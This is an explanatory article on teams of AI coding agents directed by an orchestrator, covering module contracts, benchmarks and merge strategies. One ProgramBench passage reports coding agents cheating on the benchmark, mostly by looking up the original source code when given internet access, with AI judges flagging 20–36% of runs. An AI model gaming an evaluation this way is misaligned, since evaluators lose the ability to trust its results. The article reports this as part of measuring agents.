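# Teams of specialised coding agents directed by an orchestrating agent

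## What an orchestrator and its coding agents are

A team of coding agents is a group of AI programs that write software together, directed by one of them, the orchestrator. The orchestrator receives a request from a person, divides it into subtasks, assigns each subtask to another agent (a worker), reads the results and combines them into one program. Research prototypes of such teams appeared in 2023. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both offered versions of them in their programming tools, and researchers had begun to measure when a team produces better software than a single agent.

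Every agent in the team runs on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. The model can't carry out commands itself, so it becomes a coding agent only when ordinary software runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file, change a line or run the tests. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. This repeats until the model stops. Engineers call this software the harness. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes among the harness's parts the tools, the memory, the checks on the model's output, the limits on what the agent may access and the loop itself. In a team, the harness also carries messages between agents.

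A model's context is the text it can see when it acts. Each agent has its own context, which has a maximum length, but problems can start well before it is full. OpenAI's documentation for its coding tool Codex distinguishes context pollution, where test logs and other noisy output bury useful information, from context rot, where performance declines as less relevant detail fills the conversation. Avoiding these problems is much of the practical reason for using workers, since a worker can read fifty files in its own context and send the orchestrator a paragraph.

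### One request through a team

Suppose a user asks for a program that reads bank statements, sorts the payments into categories and draws a chart of monthly spending. The orchestrator might divide this into three modules: a reader, a sorter and a chart. Before the workers start, it decides how the modules will connect. The reader will have a function, `read_statement(file)`, that returns a list of payments, each with a date, a payee and an amount in cents. The functions and data types through which one part of a program uses another make up an API (application programming interface). The worker that writes the chart module needs to know the API but not how the reader handles different banks' file formats. If the orchestrator also writes down what each module must provide to the others, that document is a contract.

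The orchestrator then starts three workers, none of which has seen the discussion so far. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a worker on a team loads the project's general instructions and a prompt from the orchestrator, but not the orchestrator's conversation history. If the user mentioned in passing that some statements are in euros, and the orchestrator leaves this out of the prompt, the worker writing the reader won't have that information.

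Each worker now runs its own loop, writing its module, testing it, and reporting back. The report is usually short. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a worker that does a side task in its own context and "returns only the summary". The orchestrator therefore has only the summary, plus any code and test results it opens itself.

Suppose the worker on the chart assumes the amounts are in euros rather than cents. Its tests pass because it wrote them under the same assumption, and the reader module's tests pass too. The error appears only when the orchestrator runs the three modules together and the chart shows someone spending 90,000 euros a month on groceries. The orchestrator has to notice this, work out which module is at fault and send it back. This stage, combining separately written parts into one working program, is called integration.

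### The mixture of experts and how far it resembles a team

Some people call such a team a mixture of experts, a name that comes from neural networks. In 1991 Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, took on a known fault of single networks: when one network has to learn several different subtasks, what it learns for one interferes with the others, and it learns slowly and generalises badly. The four researchers (Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton were the other two) trained several small networks, the experts, together with a gating network that decides how much each expert counts on a given input. The answer of the whole system is a weighted sum:

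y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) fᵢ(x)

Here x is the input, fᵢ(x) is expert i's answer, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the gate gives that expert. The weights are positive and add up to 1. If the gate gives one expert 0.9 and another 0.1, and their answers are 0.8 and 0.2, then y is 0.74.

For training, the 1991 paper departs from this sum. If the designers score only the blended answer y, each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave behind, and many experts end up working on every case. Jacobs and colleagues wanted the experts to compete. With d as the correct answer, they proposed the error

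E = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) ‖d − fᵢ(x)‖²

so that each expert has to get the whole answer right by itself. (Their simulations used a logarithmic variant, which adjusts the best-fitting expert fastest.) An expert that beats the weighted average on some input gains weight there, and one that does worse loses it. Over time the experts drift apart and specialise.

They tried this on four vowels, using recordings of 75 speakers. Different experts came to handle different pairs of similar vowels without being assigned them. Mixtures of 4 or 8 experts needed about 1,100 passes through the training data to reach the target error, while single networks with roughly as many parameters needed more than 2,200. Both kinds got 90% right on new speakers, so the mixtures learned faster but were no more accurate. Only two or three experts had any weight in the finished mixtures, so most were superfluous.

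An agent team has little in common with this design beyond having a chooser and some specialists. The gate is a small network trained on examples with known answers, whereas an orchestrator is a language model that follows written instructions and may be dividing a kind of task that is new to it. Its parameters stay fixed while it works, so it can correct a bad division only by using information in its context about the results.

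The inputs also differ. All the experts in the 1991 design receive the same x and each produces a complete answer to it, whereas each worker in a team receives a different subtask and produces a fragment of the program. The formula combines the experts' answers in a weighted sum, which can always be computed, and a bad expert with a small weight does little damage. Code modules cannot be blended by weight, and a single module with the wrong units can ruin the program, so combining the outputs, which is trivial in the formula, can be the hard step for a team.

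Joint training made the 1991 networks differ from one another, but the workers in a team are often copies of one model. Anthropic says that general-purpose workers in Claude Code run on the orchestrator's model by default, and OpenAI describes the same default for Codex. A "security expert" that shares its model with the other workers differs from them in its instructions, its tools and the information it receives.

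The analogy fits best where a team reviews code, because several agents judge the same input. Anthropic suggests having three workers examine one proposed change, one for security, one for speed and one for test coverage, and having the orchestrator combine their findings. For a team that writes a program in parts, a better comparison is a 1989 system by Hampshire and Waibel, which Jacobs and colleagues discuss as a precursor. Hampshire and Waibel knew beforehand how the task divided into subtasks, and they trained each expert separately on its own subtask.

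An early paper, Nowlan and Hinton's *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found that how the system split up a task depended strongly on what information the gate received. The same is probably true of orchestrators, since one that has read the existing code can see boundaries that are not in the user's request.

The phrase "mixture of experts" can cause confusion because, in its strict sense, it describes a design used inside many large language models. At each of many layers, a gate sends every fragment of text to a few small subnetworks. Mixtral 8x7B, released by the French company Mistral AI in 2023, uses two out of eight. Whether a model has this design is independent of how many coding agents run on it.

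### Who talks to whom

A team also needs a pattern of communication. If all n workers may talk to each other, there are n(n−1)/2 channels, one for each pair. If each worker talks only to a central orchestrator, there are n channels. The two numbers are equal for three workers, but they are 10 and 5 for five workers, and 190 and 20 for twenty.

Frederick Brooks described the limits of adding people to a project in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), which drew on his experience managing the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. His best-known sentence is "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Newcomers need training, which takes time from the people who already know the project, and the work has to be divided again. Where every part must be coordinated with every other, the effort of communication grows with the number of pairs and can cancel out what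 the extra people contribute. Brooks also took up a remedy from his colleague Harlan Mills, the "surgical team", in which one programmer designs and writes the essential code and the others support that person. This arrangement roughly resembles an orchestrator with workers.

How much of this applies to agents is partly an empirical question. An agent doesn't need months of training, but it needs a briefing every time because it starts without the orchestrator's conversation. Each message takes time to send and also takes up room in the receiving agent's context.

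A central orchestrator reduces the number of channels, but with twenty workers it has twenty reports to read, and a detail that one worker needs from another can be lost in either of the two summaries it passes through. The channel count also leaves out communication through files. In OpenAI's Agents API, which outside developers use to build their own agents, the orchestrator and its workers share one file system. A worker can change a file that another relies on without messaging anyone, which is why OpenAI tells developers that agents editing the same files must coordinate their changes.

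### From MetaGPT to Codex and Claude Code

The first well-known teams copied the organisation of a software company. In ChatDev, which Chen Qian and colleagues introduced in the summer of 2023, language models play the roles of chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester. They design, code and test software through a series of conversations, each between two agents. MetaGPT, which Sirui Hong and colleagues introduced the same summer, has a product manager, an architect, a project manager, engineers and a tester. Its agents exchange structured documents, such as requirements and interface designs, instead of conversing freely. In both systems, people set the roles and their order before any request arrived.

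The commercial tools leave more of that to the model. They call a worker a subagent. Willison noted in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* that Codex's subagents became generally available in March 2026, after some weeks of preview, and found them very similar to those in Claude Code. Codex comes with three kinds: an "explorer" that mainly reads code, a "worker" that writes and repairs it, and a general-purpose default. Users can add their own by writing a short file with a name, a description and instructions, and can pick a different model for each. Codex waits for all the requested results, then gives one combined answer. In one sample request in OpenAI's *Subagents*, six agents examine the same change, each for a different concern, such as security, bugs or maintainability.

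According to that edition of the documentation, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. In the newer edition, Codex can also delegate when a project's instruction files call for it, and in the related product ChatGPT Work, a setting called Ultra lets the model delegate on its own initiative. OpenAI still advises users to begin with tasks that are mostly reading, and to be more careful when several agents write code at once, because their edits can conflict.

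Claude Code can run multiple agents in several ways, which Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* sorts partly by who coordinates the work. With ordinary subagents, the orchestrator delegates tasks within one session and collects the results. Each subagent has its own context, instructions, tools and permissions. A subagent can also have a separate working copy of the project's files, called a worktree, to prevent clashes. One packaged command splits a large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each in its own worktree.

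Agent teams are an experimental feature that users have to switch on. A "lead" session creates a shared list of tasks, and the other sessions, its "teammates", take tasks from the list or receive them from the lead. Teammates can't claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete, and a file lock stops two of them from claiming the same one. Any teammate can message any other by name, so a team with a lead and five teammates has 15 possible channels, compared with 5 if every message went through the lead. (Anthropic also lets named subagents message each other, so subagents and agent teams overlap.) Teammates share one copy of the files, and two that edit the same file will overwrite each other's work, so Anthropic advises giving each teammate different files to edit. It recommends a single session or subagents instead of a team for sequential tasks or work with many dependencies.

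The third arrangement, a dynamic workflow, removes the orchestrator from most of the run. The model first writes a script, and the harness then executes it, starting many subagents and passing their results along. Anthropic says the difference is that the script holds the plan, so the model doesn't decide turn by turn what to do next. Intermediate results stay in the script instead of entering the model's context, and the model receives only the final answer. People can read the script before it runs and reuse it later. The arrangement is presumably weak when something happens that the script has no branch for. Anthropic's examples are large, repetitive tasks, such as migrating 500 files.

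Both companies meter their models by the token, a unit of text, and warn that several agents use more tokens than one agent on a comparable job, which makes them more expensive.

### The benchmarks

To compare a team with a single agent, researchers need programming tasks large enough to be worth dividing. The comparisons below mainly use three collections of such tasks.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation, and requires the agent to write source code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg, and the median original has 8,635 lines of code. The agent may choose any programming language, but it gets no outline to fill in and has no internet access. Internet access is blocked to prevent cheating.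 In a side experiment where four models had access, a panel of AI judges flagged between 20% and 36% of the runs of the three stronger models for cheating, mostly for looking up the original code.

Scoring uses tests that the agent never sees. The researchers had another agent probe each original program with varied inputs and record what it did, then discarded any test that the original did not reliably pass or that a dummy program could pass. The median task has 770 tests. Because they check only behaviour, a solution can have any internal structure. The main score counts a task as solved only if every test passes. In May 2026, none of nine models, each working as a single agent in a minimal harness, solved a task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. The models also tended to put everything into one long file, whereas the median original program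 has 50 files. This habit would be awkward for an orchestrator, which can only assign modules that exist in its design.

NL2Repo gives the agent an empty folder and a requirements document in ordinary language. The agent has to produce an installable Python library, which the benchmark scores with the original project's tests. Commit0, which covers 54 Python libraries, gives the agent much more to work with. For each library, the agent receives a specification and the library's own files with the working code replaced by stubs, which are functions with names and inputs but no code inside. The agent can also run the unit tests while it works.

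Commit0, ProgramBench and NL2Repo all draw on public software, so a model may have seen the original code in training. They differ in how much they leave the orchestrator to decide. Commit0 supplies the API and the division into modules, so a team only has to fill in the code and make the parts work together. In ProgramBench and NL2Repo, the orchestrator must first decide how to divide the program, and a bad division can make the program fail even if the workers make no mistakes.

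## Splitting a program into high-level APIs

An orchestrator that starts from an empty folder has to decide where one module ends and the next begins. Parnas (1972) gave the best-known rule for this, called information hiding, in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. He advised programmers to start by listing the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and then to hide each one inside its own module. By this standard, a split is good if programmers can use each module through its API without knowing what it hides, so they only have to rewrite one module when they reverse a decision.

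### Information hiding

Parnas demonstrated the principle on a program that makes an index. The program takes lines of text and produces every rotation of each line, so that "red brick house" also yields "brick house red" and "house red brick". It then prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. Parnas thought most programmers would turn each step into a module, with separate modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing. These modules would all work directly on tables in memory, so they would all depend on how the tables store text.

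Parnas's alternative has a module whose only job is storing the lines. The other modules get text from it by calling functions such as `CHAR(r,w,c)`, which returns character c of word w in line r. If the programmers first pack four characters into each memory cell and later decide against it, they have to change every module in the step-by-step version but only the storage module in Parnas's.

The two versions could be identical as running programs but divide the work differently. Parnas defined a module as a responsibility assignment rather than a piece of code, which makes his rule easy to apply to agents. He also expected separate groups to start work sooner under information hiding, because they would only have to agree on function names and inputs, whereas shared tables need careful joint design. He supported this with argument and experience from a class project, but did not measure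 development time.

It is still tempting to divide a program by its steps, as the orchestrator did with the bank-statement program in the previous section. The reader module hides the banks' file formats, which are likely to change, but all three modules depend on amounts being in cents. A small money module, with functions for adding and displaying amounts, would have hidden the unit from the others.

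An API can also guarantee too much. Parnas's own rotation module guaranteed the order in which it listed the rotations, although the other modules could have worked without it. Parnas called the guarantee a design error because it ruled out a version of the module that produces the rotations already in alphabetical order.

### What a contract has to state

A module's contract states what workers need to know to use the module, however well it hides its workings. For example, an invoicing program might have four modules. Storage keeps the customer and invoice records, tax calculates what is due, the renderer lays out an invoice as a PDF, and the command line lets a user type commands such as `print 1042`.

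| The contract states | In the invoicing program | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Names | The tax function is `calculate_tax(invoice)` | The renderer calls `compute_tax`, which does not exist |
| Types | It returns one whole number | The renderer expects a list, with one tax amount per item |
| Errors | `load_invoice` raises an error for an unknown number | Storage returns nothing and the renderer prints a blank invoice |
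| Units | Amounts are in cents, and a 20% rate is 0.2 | The tax module multiplies by 20 and charges 2,000% |
| Shared state | Only storage assigns invoice numbers | Storage and the command line both assign number 1042 |

Names and types are the easiest parts of an API to write down in a form that software can use. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a contract records the name of each function or class, how to call it and the structure of what it returns. The harness turns these entries into stubs, so a worker can import a module that another worker hasn't written yet.

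Errors take more thought, because the contract also has to cover which inputs a module must accept. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, examined long runs in which programs began failing tests they had passed earlier. In the team runs, 15 of the 22 breakages the researchers could explain came from an edit to code that every input passes through. Usually an agent had added an error check there that rejected valid inputs belonging to other features. For instance, one orchestrator rebuilding a compiler added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break, and so rejected every import line. Edits of this kind also caused 15 of 27 breakages in single-agent runs, so the mistake isn't specific to teams.

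Some evidence from robotics supports declaring units and shared resources. In *ECM Contracts* (2026), each module's interface lists its units, its coordinate frame and any hardware it needs exclusively. Annotators who saw only these declarations, and did not know what had gone wrong, predicted the conflict in all six cases of mismatched frames, resources claimed by two modules, or incompatible service guarantees.

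Shared state is easy to overlook when the modules seem obvious. Lyu and colleagues had a team write an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The orchestrator wrote the core and gave each of the nine standard libraries to a worker. Two of these libraries, for debugging and for coroutines (functions that can pause and resume), need access to the call stack, the interpreter's record of which functions are running. No agent was responsible for providing this access. Of the 76 hidden tests that a single agent passed and the team failed, 69 depended on it. The team and the single agent each had only one run, so this is weak evidence of how often teams make the mistake. An orchestrator that had started from difficult decisions, such as how a function can pause, might have noticed the need for access to the call stack before handing out the libraries.

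Two modules can also agree and both be wrong. *WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark of changes that span several code repositories, includes a task in which an agent had to pass error details between two connected programs, Sentry and Symbolicator. The task required a structured object with a type and an optional module name. The agent used the same incorrect format on both sides, and its 18 local tests passed. Comparing the modules with each other can't reveal this, so somebody has to compare the contract with the original request.

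Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* that a version-controlled specification should also be the contract between people and agents. They present this as a first step rather than a tested theory, since they know of no peer-reviewed study that has measured the effect.

### What a contract saves and what it costs

Suppose a worker takes 30 minutes to write the storage module, 40 for tax, 50 for the renderer and 20 for the command line. The renderer depends on storage and tax, and the command line depends on the renderer. An agent that writes the modules one after another takes 140 minutes.

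A team that works in dependency order can write storage and tax at the same time. That takes 40 minutes, after which the renderer takes 50 and the command line 20, so the program is ready after 110 minutes. With a contract and stubs, no worker has to wait for another's code. The orchestrator spends 15 minutes on the contract, then all four workers start together, and the slowest finishes the renderer 50 minutes later. If integration takes 25 minutes, the total is 90.

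The team finishes 20 minutes sooner, but its agents do 180 minutes of work in total instead of 140. If integration takes more than 45 minutes, following the dependencies would have been faster.

In practice, integration may take a larger share of the work than the 14% in this example. Xue and colleagues analysed 104 NL2Repo tasks in which workers coordinated through free-form messages, and had a language model label what the agents were doing. Rework caused by incompatible decisions at module boundaries used 22.2% of the tokens.

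An orchestrator can also assign modules so that fewer boundaries fall between workers. In the 110-minute plan, the tax module, the renderer and the command line are written one after another anyway, so one worker can write all three while a second writes storage. The team finishes just as early, and only the boundary between storage and the renderer separates code written in different contexts.

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, express this trade-off as a formula. For a division P of the files among workers, they try to minimise

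T(P) = W(P) + α C(P)

W(P) is the time taken by the longest sequential chain of work. C(P) is the total coupling between dependent files that belong to different workers, estimated from the function and class names the files share. The constant α sets the weight of coupling relative to time. A finer split usually reduces W and raises C.

The Co-Coder system first has a model outline what each file defines and which other files it imports. It then separates out files that most others import, such as a file of constants, because files throughout the program will depend on them whichever worker writes them. It puts top-level files that import most others in one group, to be integrated late. Co-Coder divides the remaining files into tightly connected groups and gives each group to a worker.

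On 18 Python projects averaging 12 files, Co-Coder's division of the work raised the test pass rate by 14 points, was 2.1 times as fast, and cut the cost by 35% compared with writing the files in sequence. Splitting the projects file by file was 1.56 times as fast as writing them in sequence but raised the cost by 60%. Co-Coder's advantage was largest on the projects with the densest dependencies between files.

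### Contract-Coding

Users rarely supply a contract with their request. Lin, Zhao and Shi (2026), in *Contract-Coding*, had agents derive one from a loosely worded request, then had workers write the files from it in parallel. They describe the usual alternative, writing one file after another, with the formula

P(R|I) = ∏ᵢ P(fᵢ | f₁, …, fᵢ₋₁, I)

Here I is the user's intent, fᵢ is the i-th file and R is the repository, meaning the complete set of files. The probability of arriving at R is the product of the probabilities of the individual files, each given the intent and all the files before it. An error in an early file can therefore spread to every later one, and the agent has more to read each time. With a contract C, Lin and colleagues replace this by

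P(R|I) ≈ P(C|I) × ∏ᵢ P(fᵢ|C)

The agents first derive the contract from the intent. Each file then depends only on the contract, which leaves less to read. In the largest project tested, the contract was about 1,900 tokens long, compared with 8,857 for the code.

A generator agent builds up the contract through small additions and updates, and the system rejects any change that would create a circular dependency between modules. A discriminator agent then goes through the draft once, checking whether the architecture is sound and rejecting any module whose description lacks detail. The resulting document contains the product requirements, the directory structure, shared constants and global state, the dependencies, and the classes and functions of each file. It also records each file's owner, version and status.

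Workers take the tasks marked TODO or ERROR. When a worker finishes, the task becomes DONE, and a critic agent compares the code with the contract. The task then becomes VERIFIED or goes back to its owner as an ERROR. The run ends when every task is VERIFIED or the system reaches its round limit.

#### When the files are independent

In the second formula, a file no longer depends on the intent or on the other files. The contract must therefore include everything the user wanted and everything the modules assume about each other. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the second requirement, saying that the independence holds if the contract captures enough about the interfaces.

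Workers who can't see each other's code share only the contract, so they independently make any choices it leaves open. In a working program, however, the choices made in different files may have to agree. Suppose that two modules use the same records and the contract doesn't specify whether these are in a list or a dictionary. If each worker picks one at random, the choices will match only half the time, and the program will work only when they do. Adding a line to the contract that specifies the data structure prevents the mismatch.

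Lin and colleagues write that their drafting and auditing guarantee a sufficient contract, but they concede that the drafting may be imperfect. In one of their runs, for example, which built an aeroplane game, the worker on collisions assumed that a `Player` had a width and a height. The worker on `Player` had followed the contract, which listed only position and health. A reviewing agent noticed the mismatch, added the two attributes to the contract and sent the task back. The system recovered because an agent compared the two pieces of code, and the formula leaves out that information.

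#### The Greenfield-5 results

Lin and colleagues tested the system on Greenfield-5, their own set of five game projects, with ten runs of each. Reviewers checked whether a game ran for a minute without crashing, whether it responded to the player and whether it followed its own rules. The score is the average of these three checks, in percent.

| Project | Contract-Coding | Contract-Coding without parallel work | OpenHands | Gemini Studio |
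|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku (a board game) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Plane Battle | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| City Sim | 87 | 85 | 63 | 87 |
| Snake++ | 80 | 78 | 50 | 83 |
| Roguelike (a dungeon game) | 47 | 47 | 30 | 63 |

On Roguelike, the largest project, Contract-Coding scored 47% and Gemini Studio, a commercial tool in which a single model writes the whole program, scored 63%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the contract, because Contract-Coding ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with a context of 16,000 tokens, while Gemini Studio used the newer Gemini 3 Flash Preview with a context of more than 200,000. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, scored 30% with the same model and context limit as Contract-Coding.

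The average also doesn't show how the Roguelike games failed. Contract-Coding scored 90% for running without a crash, but only 20% for responding to the player and 30% for following the rules. Gemini Studio scored 70%, 70% and 50% on the same measures. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to logic errors inside individual modules, though they also mention the difficulty of integrating so many coupled files. Modules that don't fit together could equally explain why a game runs but doesn't respond to the player.

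Lin and colleagues' comparison of the system with and without parallel work is more informative, because the model and the contract stay the same. On Roguelike both versions scored 47%, but the parallel one took 232 seconds instead of 510. When they removed the contract, the score fell from 100% to 65% on Plane Battle and from 100% to 85% on Gomoku. So the contract allowed parallel work without a loss of quality, at least on small games. 8,857 tokens of code is probably less than a tenth of what the larger ProgramBench programs need.

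### Unstated assumptions

Every contract leaves some assumptions unstated. Suppose there are 40, and for each one the workers on both sides have a 0.98 probability of assuming the same thing. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that all of them match is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45, so the program is more likely than not to contain a mismatch. If the orchestrator writes 30 of them into the contract, leaving 10 unstated, the probability of a complete match rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82.

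This calculation is rough. Workers that run on the same model probably share many habits, which makes a complete match more likely than calculated. Some mismatches are harmless, while others show up immediately. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a run in which the coding tool Kimi Code gave the code and the tests of a Python library to different workers without a complete shared API contract. The first test run on the combined work had nine failures, which the orchestrator had to resolve.

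In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) measured what happens as a specification becomes less complete. He used 51 tasks that each ask for one Python class, a set of functions that work on the same stored data. Two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote alternate functions of the class without communicating, and a script combined them. To provoke conflicts, he told one agent to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, where a program looks items up by a key. For comparison, a single agent wrote the whole class with no such instruction. Unlike the pair, it also saw the constructor, the code that sets up the stored data.

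| What the agents received | Single agent: tests passed | Two agents: tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions, naming the data structures, with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| The same without the examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Short descriptions that don't name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Only the names of the functions and their inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Removing detail from the specifications lowered the pair's score by about 34 points and the single agent's by about 33. The pair stayed about 30 points behind the single agent at every level of detail, so fuller specifications helped both arrangements about equally. Chacón Sartori found a similar pattern with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

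Part of the disadvantage came from the missing constructor. In a further experiment with 50 tasks, he showed it to both agents and told them to keep it unchanged. Averaged over the four levels, the gap fell from 31 points to 16. He argues that the remaining 16 points come from working independently, not from the opposed instructions. But every pair he tested had opposed instructions, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

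He also tested whether a third agent could merge two conflicting halves written from the barest specification, using 53 tasks. With the full specification, the merging agent's classes passed 88.9% of the tests, about the same as a single agent's 88.3%. With only the names and inputs, it reached 52.7%, and a software-generated report of the conflicts did not improve this figure. Knowing that one half has a list and the other a dictionary is of little use without knowing which is right. For one class, which keeps students' grades, the halves passed none of the 31 tests when a script joined them. The merging agent passed 30 with the full specification, 14 with the bare one, and 2 with the bare one plus the conflict report.

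However, a merging agent given the full specification and one short class may simply be writing the class again, as a single agent would. An orchestrator can't rely on the merging agent to do this when the program is too large for one context.

Parnas would not have divided these classes, because he put a data structure in the same module as the functions that read and modify it, and the pairs had to share such a structure. The 30-point loss is therefore better attributed to a bad boundary, made worse by conflicting instructions, than to teamwork in general. The experiment also helps reconcile Chacón Sartori's recommendation that specifications name the data structures with Parnas's advice that modules hide them. The contract can leave out a structure that one worker owns, but it must describe one that several workers have to use.

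### Boundaries that emerge during the writing

Parnas's method begins with a list of decisions that may change, but programmers don't always know enough to write that list. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) is a benchmark built around this difficulty. In each of its 36 problems, a single agent writes a program and then repeatedly extends its own code to meet new specifications. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. The next specification adds JavaScript and C++, the one after that adds searches by code structure, and the last adds three more languages. An agent that has built the rules of Python into the whole program has to rewrite it at the second stage, which it could have avoided by putting each language behind a common API.

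The agents mostly extended existing functions, and in 77% of the runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complex. When Orlanski and colleagues prompted the agents to write cleaner code, the first version improved, but the code then deteriorated at the same rate. The newest model they tested was GPT-5.5, and later models may do better. Code with its complexity concentrated in a few functions would be awkward to divide among a team, because many new features would require changes to the same functions and the workers would get in each other's way.

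Existing code can help an orchestrator find the boundaries. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) reports on a change to a basic architectural rule in a 717,000-line program. The agent's first specification covered 110 files. In 14 further sessions, averaging 35 minutes each, the agent compared the specification with the code and made about 85 corrections. By the end, the specification covered 160 files because the agent kept finding dependencies it had missed. This checking took about eight hours, and no worker could safely have started before it was finished. Even then, the full extent of the change was apparently unclear, since the report's title mentions 189 files.

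An orchestrator planning a new program has no code to check its plan against. It could let one agent write a rough version first and then divide the program, but less of the work would be done in parallel. Otherwise it has to expect workers to revise the contract as they go. Xue and colleagues ran their system on NL2Repo, and in 62% of the tasks workers changed an interface that others relied on, even though the orchestrator had planned the modules and their dependencies beforehand. Xue and colleagues criticise Contract-Coding because it merges changes to the contract only after all the workers in a round have finished, by which time the affected workers have already written their modules against the old version.

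## Keeping separately written parts compatible

Workers often change a module's API after others have begun to rely on it, so parts that were compatible in the plan may not work together in the program. In the invoicing program, two workers might edit the same file, and one might overwrite the other's lines. The renderer might pass two inputs to `calculate_tax` when the function accepts only one, or the call might work but return an amount in euros that the renderer treats as cents.

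*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) divides conflicts between separately written changes into textual, build and semantic conflicts. Version-control software finds textual conflicts when it combines two sets of edits. Code that merges cleanly may still have build conflicts, which compilers and similar tools find by reading the combined code. Semantic conflicts appear only in the program's behaviour when it runs, so code that builds may still, for example, calculate tax incorrectly.

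### Separate branches and merging

Most programmers keep their code in Git, which stores successive versions of a project, called commits. Each worker can have its own branch, a separate line of commits, and edit it in its own worktree. To merge two branches, Git compares both with the last version they had in common. If they changed different lines, it keeps both changes. If they changed the same lines, or if one deleted a file that the other edited, Git reports a conflict that someone has to resolve.

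Such conflicts are common when nobody coordinates the agents. Xu and colleagues replayed the merges of 716 pairs of changes, each pair proposed by coding agents at the same time to the same public project. Git reported a conflict in 19.8% of the pairs written by the same product, such as two changes from Codex, and in 41.7% of the pairs written by different products. In about 42% of the conflicts, either one agent had deleted a file that the other had changed, or both had created a file with the same name.

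Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, built a team called CAID around these ordinary Git operations. Its orchestrator starts by reading the project and making a dependency graph. The graph has a set V of units of work, usually files, and a set E of arrows, where (vᵢ, vⱼ) means that vⱼ depends on vᵢ. If Cₜ is the set of units that workers have finished and the orchestrator has merged by round t, the rule for starting a unit is

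Readyₜ(vⱼ) ⇔ vᵢ ∈ Cₜ for every (vᵢ, vⱼ) ∈ E

In the invoicing program, work on the storage and tax modules can begin immediately because they depend on no other modules. If the orchestrator has merged the tax module but the worker on storage is still testing, work on the renderer can't begin because it depends on storage.

Before assigning anything, the orchestrator makes sure that the project runs, adds any missing stubs and commits the result to the main branch, so that all workers start from the same version. It divides the work into no more groups than there are workers and keeps files with circular dependencies in the same group. Each worker then receives a worktree copied from the main branch and a structured assignment that lists the file, the functions to write and their dependencies. A few files that affect the whole package are off limits to workers.

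After writing its code, a worker runs the tests that use the files it changed and fixes any failures before it commits. The orchestrator then tries to merge the branch into the main one. If Git reports a conflict, the worker that submitted the commit copies the latest main branch into its worktree, resolves the conflict there and submits again. This worker still has its own change in context, although it may have little information about the conflicting one. After a successful merge, the orchestrator updates the graph and hands out the next unit. The run ends when the orchestrator has merged every unit or the team reaches its step limit.

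The tests run in the worker's own copy before the merge, so they don't show that the merged program works. Commit0 makes this check unusually strong because it supplies the tests that determine the score. A team starting from an empty folder would have to write its own tests.

### What CAID gained and cost

Geng and Neubig compared CAID with a single agent on a 16-library subset of Commit0, where CAID used four workers, and on PaperBench, where it used two. In PaperBench, agents write code to reproduce a published research paper. For this comparison, a language model graded the code without running the full experiments.

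| Benchmark and model | Score, single agent → CAID | Minutes, single agent → CAID | CAID's cost relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 → 59.1 | 12 → 26 | 4.3 times |
| Commit0, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 → 57.0 | 13 → 32 | 2.8 times |
| Commit0, GLM 4.7 | 42.9 → 46.5 | 15 → 23 | 2.9 times |
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 → 63.3 | 30 → 35 | 2.0 times |
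| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 → 36.1 | 42 → 51 | 2.4 times |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0 → 45.4 | 20 → 24 | 1.7 times |

The paper's abstract gives improvements of 25.6 points on PaperBench and 14.7 on Commit0. Both come from MiniMax 2.5, which did very badly on PaperBench as a single agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best single agent of the three on both benchmarks, gained about 6 points on each. GLM 4.7's gain on Commit0 varied too much across the libraries to be statistically significant.

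CAID took longer than the single agent in every case, even though its workers ran at the same time. Geng and Neubig attribute this partly to merging, which happens one branch at a time and has to wait for tests. The team also took far more steps, averaging 313 on Commit0 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 85 for the single agent. Raising the single agent's limit from 100 steps to 200 improved its score little and sometimes lowered it, so the extra steps were more useful to the team.

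To find out how much the separate worktrees contributed, Geng and Neubig also ran a version in which all workers shared one copy of the files and the orchestrator told them not to interfere with each other's work. On Commit0 this version scored 56.1, halfway between the single agent's 53.1 and CAID's 59.1. On PaperBench it scored 55.5, below the single agent's 57.2. The instruction is probably harder to follow on PaperBench, where workers create files as they go and the orchestrator has no existing structure to divide.

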